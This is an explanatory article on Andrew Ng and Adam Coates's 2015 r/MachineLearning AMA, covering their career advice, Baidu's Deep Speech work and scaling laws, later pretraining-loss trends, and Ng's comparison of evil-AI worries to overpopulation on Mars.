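# Andrew Ng and Adam Coates's 2015 AMA on r/MachineLearning, and Ng's Mars comparison

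## What was the 2015 AMA, and what did it cover?

On 14 April 2015 Andrew Ng and Adam Coates, who led artificial intelligence research at the Chinese search company Baidu, answered questions on r/MachineLearning, Reddit's forum for machine-learning research. In an AMA, short for "ask me anything", readers post questions and a guest replies in the same thread. Ng and Coates wrote about deep learning, in which many-layered neural networks learn their own features from data, and about how to build a career in it. They also explained why they did their research in a company and what they expected from bigger computers and better speech recognition. That same spring the press widely quoted Ng's remark that working to stop AI turning evil was like working on overpopulation on Mars. The remark had appeared in print by late February, weeks before the AMA, and the two main contemporary accounts of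 the session do not mention it.

The fuller of those accounts is Analytics Vidhya's *Key Takeaways from Andrew Ng and Adam Coates AMA on Reddit* (2015), which the data-science site published ten days after the session. It consists mostly of quoted answers under eight headings. The editors noted that Ng and Coates had answered together, so an "I" in the quotations could be either of them, except in one answer where Ng identifies himself. The other account, Zhang Tianlei and Huang Liwei's *百度吴恩达:深度学习的前沿正转向高性能计算* ("Baidu's Andrew Ng: the frontier of deep learning is shifting to high-performance computing", 2015), is in Chinese. Written for the technology site InfoQ a month after the session, it paraphrases the answers and credits nearly all of them to Ng. Both accounts are selective. Half of Analytics Vidhya's headings concern study and jobs, probably because its readers are learning data science,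 while Zhang and Huang gave more room to computing and theory.

### The guests and the forum

Much of the audience knew Ng as a teacher. In 2011, he taught an online machine-learning class to more than 100,000 students, which led him to co-found the online-course company Coursera, according to Stanford HAI's profile *Andrew Ng*. Analytics Vidhya's editors found the Reddit thread full of thanks for the class. Ng had also founded Google's deep-learning team, later known as Google Brain. In May 2014, Baidu (2014) announced his appointment as chief scientist, in charge of two laboratories in Beijing and a new one in Silicon Valley. He took leave from Stanford and gave up his daily duties at Coursera but remained its chairman. That June, Davis (2014) reported in *Baidu gets ex-Google scientist Ng in race for AI research* that Baidu was putting $300 million into the project and that Ng and Coates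 were already hiring.

Coates ran the Silicon Valley lab. He told Kruse (2017), in the podcast interview *Adam Coates, Director of Baidu Silicon Valley AI Lab*, that he had gone to Stanford in 2000 planning to leave after a bachelor's degree. But he flew remote-controlled helicopters as a hobby, and Ng had a project to make one fly itself. The aerodynamics of a flip were too complicated for anyone to write down, so the group recorded a human pilot flying the same routine several times and used a learning algorithm to work out the manoeuvre that the slightly imperfect attempts had in common. Coates stayed at Stanford for a master's degree and a doctorate.

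Ng resigned from Baidu in March 2017 and has since founded several companies. The most recent is LearnVector, an AI tutoring business in which Coursera invested $100 million in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Coursera backs Andrew Ng's new AI startup with $100m*). Coates left Baidu within six months of Ng and later became an operating partner at the investment firm Khosla Ventures.

The forum had already hosted several of the best-known people in neural-network research. Yann LeCun, who had recently become director of AI research at Facebook, held his AMA on 15 May 2014. Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto and Google, followed that November. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory in Switzerland had done much of the early work on recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one step at a time), started on 4 March 2015 and was still replying days later, according to FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's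 answers from the Reddit AMA*. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal also held a session. These researchers faced many of the same questions as Ng and Coates, who were both at Baidu, so readers can compare their answers to see where the two differed from the common view.

### Getting into the field

Readers who asked how to start were advised to master the basics, then find projects and keep learning through them. Those without project ideas could begin with Kaggle, a site that runs public machine-learning competitions, but should eventually choose their own problems. They were also advised to write to professors and go to local meetups. The projects would form a portfolio, which is often enough to get a first job, and the job would speed up their learning. According to the quoted answer, Baidu Research hired researchers and engineers only for their skills and abilities, not their degrees, and a portfolio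 helped it judge those skills.

The two accounts differ on how firmly Ng dismissed the need for a doctorate. In Analytics Vidhya's extract, he called a PhD one great way to learn machine learning but said that many top researchers do not have one. In Zhang and Huang's paraphrase, he replied that a degree was "absolutely" unnecessary, with an exclamation mark. The extract may have left out a blunter sentence, or the paraphrase may have made a mild one stronger. In both accounts, Ng supported his answer by saying that he had put a lot of effort into training people at Google and Baidu, and that with enough self-study, through online courses and free tutorials, a person could win a good position in an industrial research group and become an expert there.

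Ng stood to gain from this answer. He chaired a company that offered online courses, and he was hiring for a new laboratory in a place where Google and Facebook wanted the same people. That does not make the advice insincere, and Coates described the same policy elsewhere that year. He told Simonite, in *35 Innovators Under 35*, that he was recruiting people who had gained great skill from working on products and had never thought of applying it to AI. But the accounts of the AMA give no figures for how many of the lab's staff had joined without a doctorate, and Ng and Coates both had one.

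Other guests gave readers somewhat different advice. In *Reddit AMA with Yann Lecun* (2014), LeCun told undergraduates to take as many mathematics and physics courses as they could, and told prospective graduate students to choose a school for the person they wanted to work with, as long as the school was in the top fifty. This advice was clearly meant for people considering graduate school, but LeCun also urged readers to learn from online material and try things for themselves. Schmidhuber, asked to compare American and European doctorates, said he was fond of what he called the Einstein model, in which a man with a job at the patent office submits a thesis without going to graduate school.

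Ng and Coates thought outsiders could catch up for a technical reason. In their account, a program can get its knowledge of a problem from what engineers build into it by hand and from what it learns from data. Five years earlier, programs for computer vision and speech recognition relied mostly on hand-built knowledge, so newcomers had to learn a great deal about the field before they could contribute. With more data, programs could rely more on learning, and the best approach was increasingly to write a learning algorithm with a modest amount of specialist knowledge and give it a lot of data. The self-flying helicopter was an example. Ng and Coates admitted that this was "probably over-simplifying a bit", and in the quoted English they say that only computer vision has already made the change and predict that speech and language processing will follow. Zhang and Huang reported that all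 three had already changed, but the direct quotation is safer to rely on.

### Why do research in a company?

Ng and Coates concluded that if data and computation drive progress, anyone without them is at a disadvantage, however well they have studied. They wrote that the leading edge of deep learning was moving to high-performance computing, which uses supercomputer methods to make many closely linked processors work on one job. Companies could more easily build such systems and get very large amounts of data. Ng and Coates hoped that governments would increase their funding of basic research so that universities around the world could have these resources too.

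Ng and Coates called Baidu, Google and Facebook all great places to work. Analytics Vidhya's *Get Knowledge from Best Ever Data Science Discussions on Reddit* (2016), a later round-up, quotes a few more of their answers, including that Baidu Research felt like a startup, with about 40 people in the Silicon Valley team, and invested heavily in training them. This was partly a recruiting pitch, and the same round-up includes a good counterargument from Bengio's session. Bengio liked academia because he could choose what to work on, pursue long-term goals, work for humanity rather than one company, and talk about his work freely, though he granted that colleagues in the big industrial laboratories had some of that freedom too. The two views did not really conflict, since Bengio was describing freedom and Ng and Coates were describing equipment, and a researcher choosing between academia and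 industry had to decide which of these was harder to get.

Coates's own career complicates the AMA answer's claim about equipment. He told Kruse that when the Google Brain team published a well-known experiment that used 1,000 machines and about 15,000 processor cores, he asked friends what the rest of them were supposed to do, since nobody outside Google had such resources. He and his collaborators then repeated the experiment in a few days on three machines with 12 graphics processors in total. He credited some of his know-how to a period at Indiana University, where a senior professor, Geoffrey Fox, introduced him to supercomputing. Universities had run large supercomputers for physics and chemistry for years, and Fox told him that they had solved his problems 40 years earlier, when nobody cared. The chip company Nvidia also provided resources to Ng's teams at Stanford and Google when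 he first pushed for training neural networks on graphics processors, as he recalled in a November 2026 issue of his newsletter, *Jensen Huang's Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's IPO*.

So people outside companies could also work out how to do large-scale deep learning, but a company could better afford to scale it up further. By 2017 Coates's lab at Baidu was training speech networks with 10 billion connections on 40 or more graphics processors, and he expected its algorithms to run between 100 and 1,000 times faster within a few years. Part of that gain would come from better chips and part, as he put it, "just through capital", from buying more hardware and wiring it together. A university group that can barely afford three machines cannot keep up with that growth for long.

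Later events fit the prediction. Claude Fable 5.2, the new model covered in that November 2026 newsletter, comes from a company, Anthropic, and the newsletter's editors describe Nvidia as central to the world's AI industry as both a supplier and a source of funds. One release is not enough to establish how far universities have fallen behind, or how much of the world's computing power companies own, but it is an example of a leading model built by the kind of organisation Ng and Coates were recommending.

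In their joint answer, Ng and Coates said they had both learned over time to think more steps ahead, beyond writing a paper, and to plot a path by which a technology would benefit huge numbers of people. Baidu's goal was to affect hundreds of millions of users. Coates gave Simonite a more modest target for his own lab, at least 100 million people, and explained that speech came first because many people in China and other fast-growing economies were about to go online for the first time on a phone, and might find talking easier than typing. The lab's structure reflected this aim. When Coates described it to Kruse in 2017, it had speech researchers and computing engineers, but also a team of product specialists and an applied group whose job was to steer research towards things people would use. This is a coherent way to run a laboratory, but it narrows the choice of problems to those with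 a product at the end, and Bengio did not want to give up the freedom to work on others.

### Theory, practice and unlabelled data

One exchange, which only Zhang and Huang report, was about theory and practice. Ng said that fifty years ago, theory drove progress in computer science. His example was sorting. Theorists worked out that sorting *n* items takes on the order of *n* log *n* steps, which is about 20 million steps for a million items. A naive method that compares every item with every other needs around a trillion, so a programmer who knew the theory had an enormous advantage. He also mentioned the early books of Donald Knuth, who did much to found the analysis of algorithms. Theory still leads in some fields. If someone publishes a theoretical paper showing a flaw in an encryption scheme, programmers all over the world may have to change their code. Ng thought progress in machine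 learning came increasingly from practical work.

His answer on probabilistic methods provides an example. In the early days of deep learning Hinton had developed models such as the restricted Boltzmann machine, a network that assigns a probability to every pattern its inputs could form. The model computes a positive score *f*(*x*) for a pattern *x* and turns it into a probability by dividing by the total score of all possible patterns:

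*p*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) / *Z*, where *Z* = Σ *f*(*x*′) over every pattern *x*′.

*Z* is impractical to compute. With only 100 inputs that are each on or off, there are 2<sup>100</sup> patterns, roughly 10<sup>30</sup>, and no computer can add up that many terms. Researchers therefore had to train these models by random sampling and other complicated approximations. Over the following years, Ng said, they noticed that the probabilistic form usually brought no advantage, and nearly everyone moved to networks that simply compute an output. LeCun had been blunter a year earlier. In FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, he calls the Boltzmann machine a beautifully simple concept that does not scale well, and adds that he totally hates sampling.

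LeCun was also more specific about the problem with theory. He wrote that every reasonable learning method comes with some mathematical guarantee about how well it will do on new data, but the guarantees are so loose that nobody uses them to choose between models. Instead, people test models on data held back from training. He still told newcomers that the theory of deep learning was wide open. Schmidhuber valued theory more than LeCun or Ng did. When readers asked him for the discoveries that had changed the field, he began with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an optimal but impractical AI, because "heuristics come and go, while theorems last for eternity". Ng's position was thus common among people who built large systems, and he stated it as a description of where recent progress had come from, which is easier to defend than a claim about where progress must come from.

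Ng was less satisfied with the field's reliance on labelled data. Most successes of deep learning up to then had used supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, such as a photograph with the word "cat" or a recording with its transcript. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in data without any answers. Ng thought it had great potential because unlabelled data are much more plentiful, but he said that researchers had not yet found a suitable algorithm. Hinton had also argued for the potential of unsupervised learning, using a calculation. The brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the adjustable connections between its cells, and a person lives for about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so the brain has about 100,000 connections to adjust for every second of life. No teacher supplies answers at that rate, so Hinton concluded that most of the information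 must come from the senses. LeCun also expected the future to lie in unsupervised learning, but wrote that few in the field believed they had found a good way of doing it.

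## What did they say about scale and speech recognition, and did it hold up?

Ng and Coates told the forum that computing power and data drive much of the progress in deep learning. In Zhang and Huang's account, Ng added that nobody should wait for the computing power to arrive, because many of his and Coates's successes had come from seeking it out. Researchers call this approach scaling, which means improving a model by giving it more computation, data and parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

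Ng repeated this view that September. In *Baidu’s chief scientist explains why computers won’t take over the world*, he told Harris (2015) that building AI was like building a space rocket, with large computers as the engine and data as the fuel. A small engine with a lot of fuel will probably not leave the ground, and a huge engine with little fuel will not reach orbit. He said that data had piled up faster than computers could use it over the previous decade, and that computers had only recently caught up. He called this an unpopular opinion in academia. The comparison implies that whichever ingredient is scarcer holds the other back, which is a more specific claim than "bigger is better".

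### From graphics processors to supercomputers

Ng backed the claim with his own history. In 2008 he started what he believed was the first deep-learning project to use CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics processors. From 2011 his team at Google spread the work across the company's data centres, and in 2013 Coates and others built what Ng called the first deep-learning system based on high-performance computing (HPC). He later told The Next Platform, in *Baidu’s Chief Scientist on Intersection of Supercomputing, Machine Learning*, that the leading edge had moved from ordinary processors to the cloud, then graphics processors, then HPC. His own work followed a different order, with graphics processors before the cloud.

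Published papers support most of this. Ng and two colleagues published their work on graphics processors in 2009, but another group published on the same subject that year, so the claim to be "first" is hard to confirm. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012), which Ng co-wrote during his Google period, describes software that could train a network with billions of parameters on tens of thousands of processor cores.

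The 2013 system is the best documented. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) describes how the team built it from commodity parts, using 16 servers with four graphics processors each. The main difficulty was moving data between machines. One graphics processor could hold perhaps 250 million parameters, about a gigabyte, and compute the adjustments to them for each training image in milliseconds. Copying that gigabyte to another machine over ordinary Ethernet took at least eight seconds. The team therefore linked the servers with Infiniband, a supercomputer network that could make the same copy in about a seventh of a second at its top speed of 56 gigabits a second. They also divided each image among the processors, so each handled its own patch and fetched only the values it lacked from the others.

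Coates used three of these machines to repeat Google's experiment with a network of more than a billion parameters, and all 16 together could train one with 11.2 billion in about three days. Ng told the forum that the system had improved scalability by one to two orders of magnitude, or 10 to 100 times. The largest network was only 6.5 times the size of Google's but needed about 2% as many machines, so Ng's figure fits the reduction in machines better than the growth in network size.

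The larger network also did worse, which is missing from both accounts of the AMA. Both networks learned from 10 million unlabelled YouTube thumbnails, and the researchers looked for single neurons that responded to particular objects. In the 1.8-billion-parameter network, the best neuron distinguished faces from other images with 88.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 64.7%. In the 11.2-billion-parameter network, the best neuron reached 86.5%, and the results for cats and upper bodies fell further. Coates and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms. More computing power alone had not been enough, which fits the rocket comparison, because the engine grew while the fuel stayed the same, but fits a shortage of good algorithms equally well.

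### How Deep Speech turned sound into text

Ng and Coates's best evidence came from speech recognition. A conventional recogniser was a chain of parts that specialists tuned separately, including a dictionary of phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014), which Ng and Coates co-wrote and which appeared four months before the AMA, replaced most of that chain with one recurrent network.

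The system first converts a recording into a spectrogram, which lists how much power the sound has at each frequency in each short slice of time. Three layers of the network process every slice together with a few neighbours on each side. The fourth layer is bidirectional: one half reads the recording forwards and the other reads it backwards, so that later sounds can help to settle earlier ones. If *h<sub>t</sub>* is what the third layer passes up for slice *t*, the two halves compute

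*f<sub>t</sub>* = *g*(*Wh<sub>t</sub>* + *Uf*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *b*)  and  *r<sub>t</sub>* = *g*(*Wh<sub>t</sub>* + *Vr*<sub>*t*+1</sub> + *b*).

Training determines the values of *W*, *U*, *V* and *b*. The function *g* turns negative numbers into zero and caps large ones at 20. The network adds *f<sub>t</sub>* and *r<sub>t</sub>*, passes the sum through one more layer and produces a probability for each of 29 symbols in that slice: the 26 letters, a space, an apostrophe and a "blank" that stands for no letter.

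Training is also complicated by timing, because a transcript gives the letters but not when each one occurs, and a recording has many more slices than letters. Deep Speech used connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a method by Alex Graves, Schmidhuber and two colleagues. CTC lets the network output one symbol per slice, which can be a blank, and then turns the output into text by merging repeated symbols and deleting the blanks. With a hyphen for the blank, "sse-ee" becomes "se-e" and then "see". If the blank were another "e", the result would be "se".

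Many sequences reduce to the same word. Over five slices, seven of them give "see": sse-e, see-e, se--e, se-ee, -se-e, s-e-e and se-e-. CTC multiplies the probabilities of the symbols along each sequence and adds up the results:

*P*(see) = Σ *p*<sub>1</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub>) × *p*<sub>2</sub>(*s*<sub>2</sub>) × … × *p*<sub>5</sub>(*s*<sub>5</sub>), over the seven sequences *s*.

The training loss is −log *P*(see), which shrinks as the network assigns more probability to the right word, whatever the timing of its letters, so nobody has to mark where each letter begins.

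The network's own spelling was phonetic. It wrote "bostin" for "boston", and once turned "are there any tickets" into "arther n tickets". A language model, which estimates how likely a string of words is, corrected such errors. The system searched for the text *c* with the highest value of

log *P*(*c* | sound) + *α* log *P*<sub>LM</sub>(*c*) + *β* × (number of words in *c*),

where *P*<sub>LM</sub> comes from the language model and the researchers tuned *α* and *β* to balance the three terms.

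Hannun and colleagues measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. On a standard test of telephone conversations, Deep Speech scored 16.0% after training on 2,300 hours of data, against 18.4% for the best earlier system. With only 300 hours of conversations, it scored 25.9%, well behind the 20.5% of a more conventional system trained on the same collection. The conventional design improved only to 19.9% with a 2,000-hour collection. The 16.0% version of Deep Speech averaged four networks, so the extra data doesn't explain all of the improvement. Still, the results are close to what Ng and Coates described in the AMA, that hand-built knowledge is most useful when data are scarce.

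For noisy speech, the team trained on more than 7,000 hours of audio, including 5,000 that Baidu had collected from 9,600 people reading aloud. They mixed in new background noise on every pass, which gave the network over 100,000 hours of distinct audio. On 82 noisy recordings, Deep Speech had an error rate of 19.1%, compared with 30.5% for Google's system, the best of four commercial rivals. Baidu designed the test, but it scored only the recordings for which every system returned an answer, which helped the rivals because they sometimes returned nothing.

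The project still needed specialist knowledge, but for choosing the data instead of writing the program. People change their pitch and inflection when they talk over noise, and recordings from quiet rooms miss this. Someone had to know about that effect for the team to play loud noise through the readers' headphones.

### Plain recurrent networks

When a reader asked about recurrent networks, Ng and Coates explained why Deep Speech did not use long short-term memory (LSTM), a popular kind with extra "gates" that control what the network keeps from one step to the next. According to Analytics Vidhya's extract, plain recurrent networks were simple enough that the team could train larger models, which performed better. Baidu was using LSTMs for a few other problems in which distant parts of a sequence affect each other. Hannun and colleagues explained in more detail that the gates add computation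 at every step, and because the steps must run one after another, even a little extra computation can slow down everything.

Baidu's next system gave this argument some support. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) compared plain recurrent networks with gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM. At 100 million parameters, the error rates on ordinary speech were almost the same, 7.73% for the plain network and 7.78% for the gated one. On noisy speech the plain network had the lower error rate, 13.06% compared with 14.17%, and it trained faster. The plain network also had more recurrent layers, so the gates were not the only difference.

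The reasoning outlasted the choice of network. In 2017 a team at Google introduced the transformer, which has no recurrence and can process all the positions in a training text at once. It suited parallel hardware far better than either kind of recurrent network did, and became the standard design for language models.

### How far did more data help?

Baidu trained Deep Speech 2 on 11,940 hours of English speech and 9,400 hours of Mandarin. Each training run needed tens of exaflops (one exaflop here is 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations). That would take three to six weeks on one graphics processor, but Baidu's high-performance computing methods cut this to between three and five days on 16. In the AMA, Ng and Coates had valued speed mainly because it let them try more ideas. The error rate on one of Baidu's internal tests was 24.0% for Deep Speech and 13.6% for Deep Speech 2.

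Amodei and colleagues also measured what data alone contributed. They trained the same 68-million-parameter network on random samples of different sizes:

| Hours of speech | Errors, ordinary speech | Errors, noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% | 50.97% |
| 1,200 | 13.80% | 22.99% |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | 20.41% |
| 6,000 | 9.51% | 15.90% |
| 12,000 | 8.46% | 13.59% |

They described the trend as a power law, in which the error is proportional to the hours of data raised to a fixed negative power. They estimated that ten times as much data cuts the error by about 40%, which makes the power roughly −0.22. At that rate, halving the error takes about 23 times as much data, and 120,000 hours would bring the error on ordinary speech down to about 5%. But one power does not fit the whole table. The first tenfold increase in data cut the error on ordinary speech by 53% and the second by 39%,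 so the 5% forecast may be too low.

In 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues, also at Baidu, found power laws in translation, language modelling and image processing as well as speech (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*). Theory could not yet explain the steepness of the curves, which is consistent with Ng's remark in the AMA that practice was leading theory in machine learning. A company can use the finding to estimate the improvement from more data before paying for it, but each further improvement of the same size costs more than the last.

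Dario Amodei carried this line of research to other companies. Hannun and colleagues thanked him for helpful conversations in 2014, and the following year he was listed first, alphabetically, on Deep Speech 2. By 2020 he was at OpenAI, where he, the physicist Jared Kaplan and others wrote *Scaling laws for neural language models*, which reported power laws for data, model size and computation. Later work, such as *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), cites that paper and the Baidu study together. Amodei and Kaplan helped to found Anthropic in 2021. It is unclear from the publications how much of his thinking began at Baidu, but he had co-written a paper reporting a power law for speech five years before the one on language.

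### Language and unlabelled data

Ng and Coates expected speech and language to follow computer vision in relying on learned knowledge, and speech soon did. In 2017, Coates told the podcast of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that his team had suspected a lack of scale was holding speech recognition back, and that with enough data it no longer needed hand-engineered stages. He thought people might consider speech recognition solved within a few years. Deep Speech 2 had already made fewer errors than paid human transcribers on three of four tests of clearly read speech. In real background noise, however, its error rate was 21.8%, compared with 11.8% for the transcribers, and in 2017 Coates still listed crosstalk, distant speakers and long conversations as unsolved.

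All of this used supervised learning, and labels were expensive because people had to transcribe those thousands of hours of speech or read prepared text aloud. Ng told the forum that unsupervised learning still lacked a suitable algorithm, and five months later, in his interview with Harris, he called the existing ones "incredibly rudimentary." In 2017, Coates still hoped for a system that could learn the mechanics of speech from raw audio.

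For text, the method that worked was to train a large network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure of success with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees "I really like" and gives some probability to "chocolate". Over *N* such predictions, with *p<sub>i</sub>* the probability of the token that actually came next,

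loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p<sub>i</sub>*.

A probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss and one quarter adds 1.39, so better predictions mean a lower loss. The procedure resembles supervised learning because every prediction has a right answer, but the text provides the answers, so nobody has to label anything. Deep Speech already contained a crude version of this. Its language model had learned from 220 million phrases of unlabelled web text, essentially by counting which words follow which, and the team used it only to correct the main network's output.

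Developers call this stage pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most current techniques harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. So language did follow vision, and Ng was right that unlabelled data held promise and that a method was still missing. He also thought that human-level AI would need different algorithms.

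Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data let them reach the same test scores with 12 times less computation, and better designs with 3.7 times less. Much of the improvement in data came from careful filtering, not only from having more text. Patel and Han warn that filtering may matter less for large models, and that the main value of new designs was to make very large training runs possible. Even so, their result supports Ng and Coates's emphasis on data and suggests that choosing the data well is a large part of the work, as it was for Baidu's speech team.

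### The 2026 loss figures

In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for the evaluation organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

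If data and computation grow at a steady rate, a power law predicts that gains should shrink, not bend sharply like this. The pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If so, the sudden drop is partly a delayed result of the kind of scaling that Ng and Coates recommended. We can't tell from the figures, since they plot loss against time and not against computation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also notes that the set of test code was small and reports a concern that the bend comes from how OpenAI measured it, though he doubts this.

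The flat stretch before the bend is harder to fit to the 2015 account. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. The most important of these is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from how well it did. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's falling loss curve in December and made the same point about what it leaves out. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computation, so it is a form of scaling too, but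 the model improves by practising tasks, and neither account of the AMA mentions Ng or Coates discussing that.

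## What did Ng mean by comparing evil AI to overpopulation on Mars?

The earliest known version of the comparison comes from an interview with the news site Fusion in late February 2015, about six weeks before the AMA. Splinter's online copy, *The case against killer robots*, is undated, but the robotics news site Robohub (2015) linked to the article under the same title on 27 February. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had been talking about AI wiping out the human race. Ng replied that he saw no path from the software he and others were writing to software that would turn evil. He said he didn't work on preventing that for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars".

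Ng held this opinion before he made the Mars comparison. *Google Brain’s Co-inventor Tells Why He’s Building Chinese Neural Networks* (Garling, 2015), published on 2 February, included his emailed answer to a question about whether AI was a threat. Without mentioning Mars, Ng called fears of "evil killer robots" overblown and said that the biggest problem technology had posed for centuries was its challenge to labour.

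Some people at the April AMA may have seen the remark, but it is unknown whether anyone asked about it there. The Fusion article does not mention Coates, and the accounts of the AMA do not include any opinion from him on evil AI.

### How the wording changed

Ng went on using the comparison for two years. He repeated it around the time of Nvidia's 2015 conference, which ran from 16 to 20 March according to BabelTechReviews' *Nvidia’s GTC 2015 Wrap-Up* (2015). A later blog post, *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), preserves the wording from that year. In early 2016 he used it in an answer on the question site Quora, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, and again at a San Francisco conference that Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, covered for Fortune. Lynch (2017) reported it from a talk at Stanford's business school.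 The Mars half stayed much the same, but the other half did not:

| When | Where | What Ng likened to overpopulation on Mars |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Fusion | "I don't work on preventing AI from turning evil" |
| March 2015 | Around Nvidia's conference | "I don't work on not turning AI evil today" |
| Early 2016 | Quora | "Worrying about AI evil superintelligence today" |
| March 2016 | Structure Data conference | "Worrying about killer robots today" |
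| March 2017 | Stanford | "Worrying about evil AI killer robots today" |

The 2015 wording is about how Ng spends his time. Someone who builds speech recognisers can choose not to work on a remote danger and still be glad that others do. The Quora version's "worrying about" is a stronger claim, because it implies criticism of anyone who takes the danger seriously now. That version also refers specifically to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

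Ng's shift from the weaker claim to the stronger one was uneven. He had already told Fusion that it was "just not productive to work on that right now", which sounds like advice to everybody. On Quora he complained that fear of killer AI was leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom". But at Structure Data, where he used the stronger wording, he also said he didn't object to people starting committees to study the question, as long as he didn't have to sit on one.

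### The argument behind it

The interviews of 2015 to 2017 contain a fuller argument than the one-line version suggests. Put together, it goes like this:

1. No realistic path leads from present software to AI that turns evil.
2. Intelligence is not sentience. Software can become more intelligent without coming any closer to having a mind of its own.
3. Human-level AI needs significantly different algorithms and ideas.
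4. The danger may therefore be hundreds or even thousands of years away.
5. Nobody knows how to work productively on a danger that remote.
6. Job losses are a nearer harm, and governments and companies can start preparing for them.

So people should put their effort into jobs and leave evil AI to a later generation.

Ng used machine translation as evidence that AI needed new algorithms. Translation systems had been trained on nearly all the available English-Chinese parallel text, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. A lack of data could not explain this gap, so Ng concluded that "the human's learning algorithm is very different". The argument is notable because Ng believed so strongly in scale. It leaves open whether a machine has to learn as a person does in order to translate as well.

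Ng made the comparison while accepting that some AI might turn evil one day. He told Fusion that overpopulation might be a pressing problem once people had colonised Mars, with pollution killing the colonists, and he imagined someone asking how he could not care about them. He also thought computers would eventually be creative, though that too "might be hundreds of years from now".

Ng's estimate of hundreds or thousands of years was little more than a guess, and he added "I don't know" to it. When the Fusion interviewer asked about sentient AI in 40 years, when computers would be much faster, Ng talked about algorithms, and the interviewer remarked that he hadn't answered. On Quora, Ng wrote that everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough beyond supervised learning but nobody could predict when it would come, which leaves open the possibility that it will come soon.

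Ng's argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that no useful work is possible yet. A distant danger can still deserve attention if preparing for it takes a long time, and even a near one may not if nothing can be done about it. The Mars comparison makes the claim look obvious, because nobody can plan housing for a colony without knowing where it will be or how its people will live. Whether useful work on AI safety was equally impossible in 2015 is a factual question, and Ng's critics disputed that it was, along with the rest of his argument.

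### Jobs, the nearer worry

Ng wanted people to consider job losses instead. In his February 2015 email he mentioned the 3.5 million American truck drivers whose jobs self-driving cars might affect. He told Fusion that smart machines could displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. At Structure Data he predicted that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years" and suggested a basic income, in which the government pays people a living wage. He doubted that the United States was ready for one, so he proposed paying people to study. On Quora he said he hoped that online courses, including Coursera's, would be part of the solution.

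By 2026 he had largely reversed his emphasis. In *Why there will be no AI jobpocalypse* (2026), a May letter in his newsletter, The Batch, he called stories of large-scale unemployment "irresponsible and damaging" and predicted many more good jobs. He pointed out that companies were still hiring plenty of software engineers, although AI tools had affected their work the most, and that US unemployment was only 4.3%. But a national rate can hide losses in particular occupations. The same issue mentions research by Stanford economists that found falling employment among workers whose jobs AI may affect, including software developers.

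The two positions are technically compatible. In 2016 Ng expected a painful period of retraining, not permanent mass unemployment, and in 2026 he still acknowledged that AI was changing people's work in hard and stressful ways. But he had originally asked people to worry about jobs instead of killer robots, and by then he attributed both fears partly to hype.

### The Senate estimate

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signers included Hinton and Bengio. A week later, in the letter *Existential Risk?* (2023), Ng wrote that he didn't understand how AI could cause extinction but felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind. He said he would talk to people who did see a risk.

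Ng reported back in October in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published in The Batch. The people he consulted had described a bad actor using AI to make a bioweapon, or an AI inadvertently driving humans to extinction, as humans have done to other species. Ng found these arguments vague and thought they came down to "it could happen". He wrote that he couldn't disprove them, just as he couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out. This comparison is more dismissive than the one with Mars, because overpopulation on Mars might well happen eventually, while nobody has a reason to expect the aliens. He also said the fear was already doing harm, because some high-school students had become apprehensive about AI.

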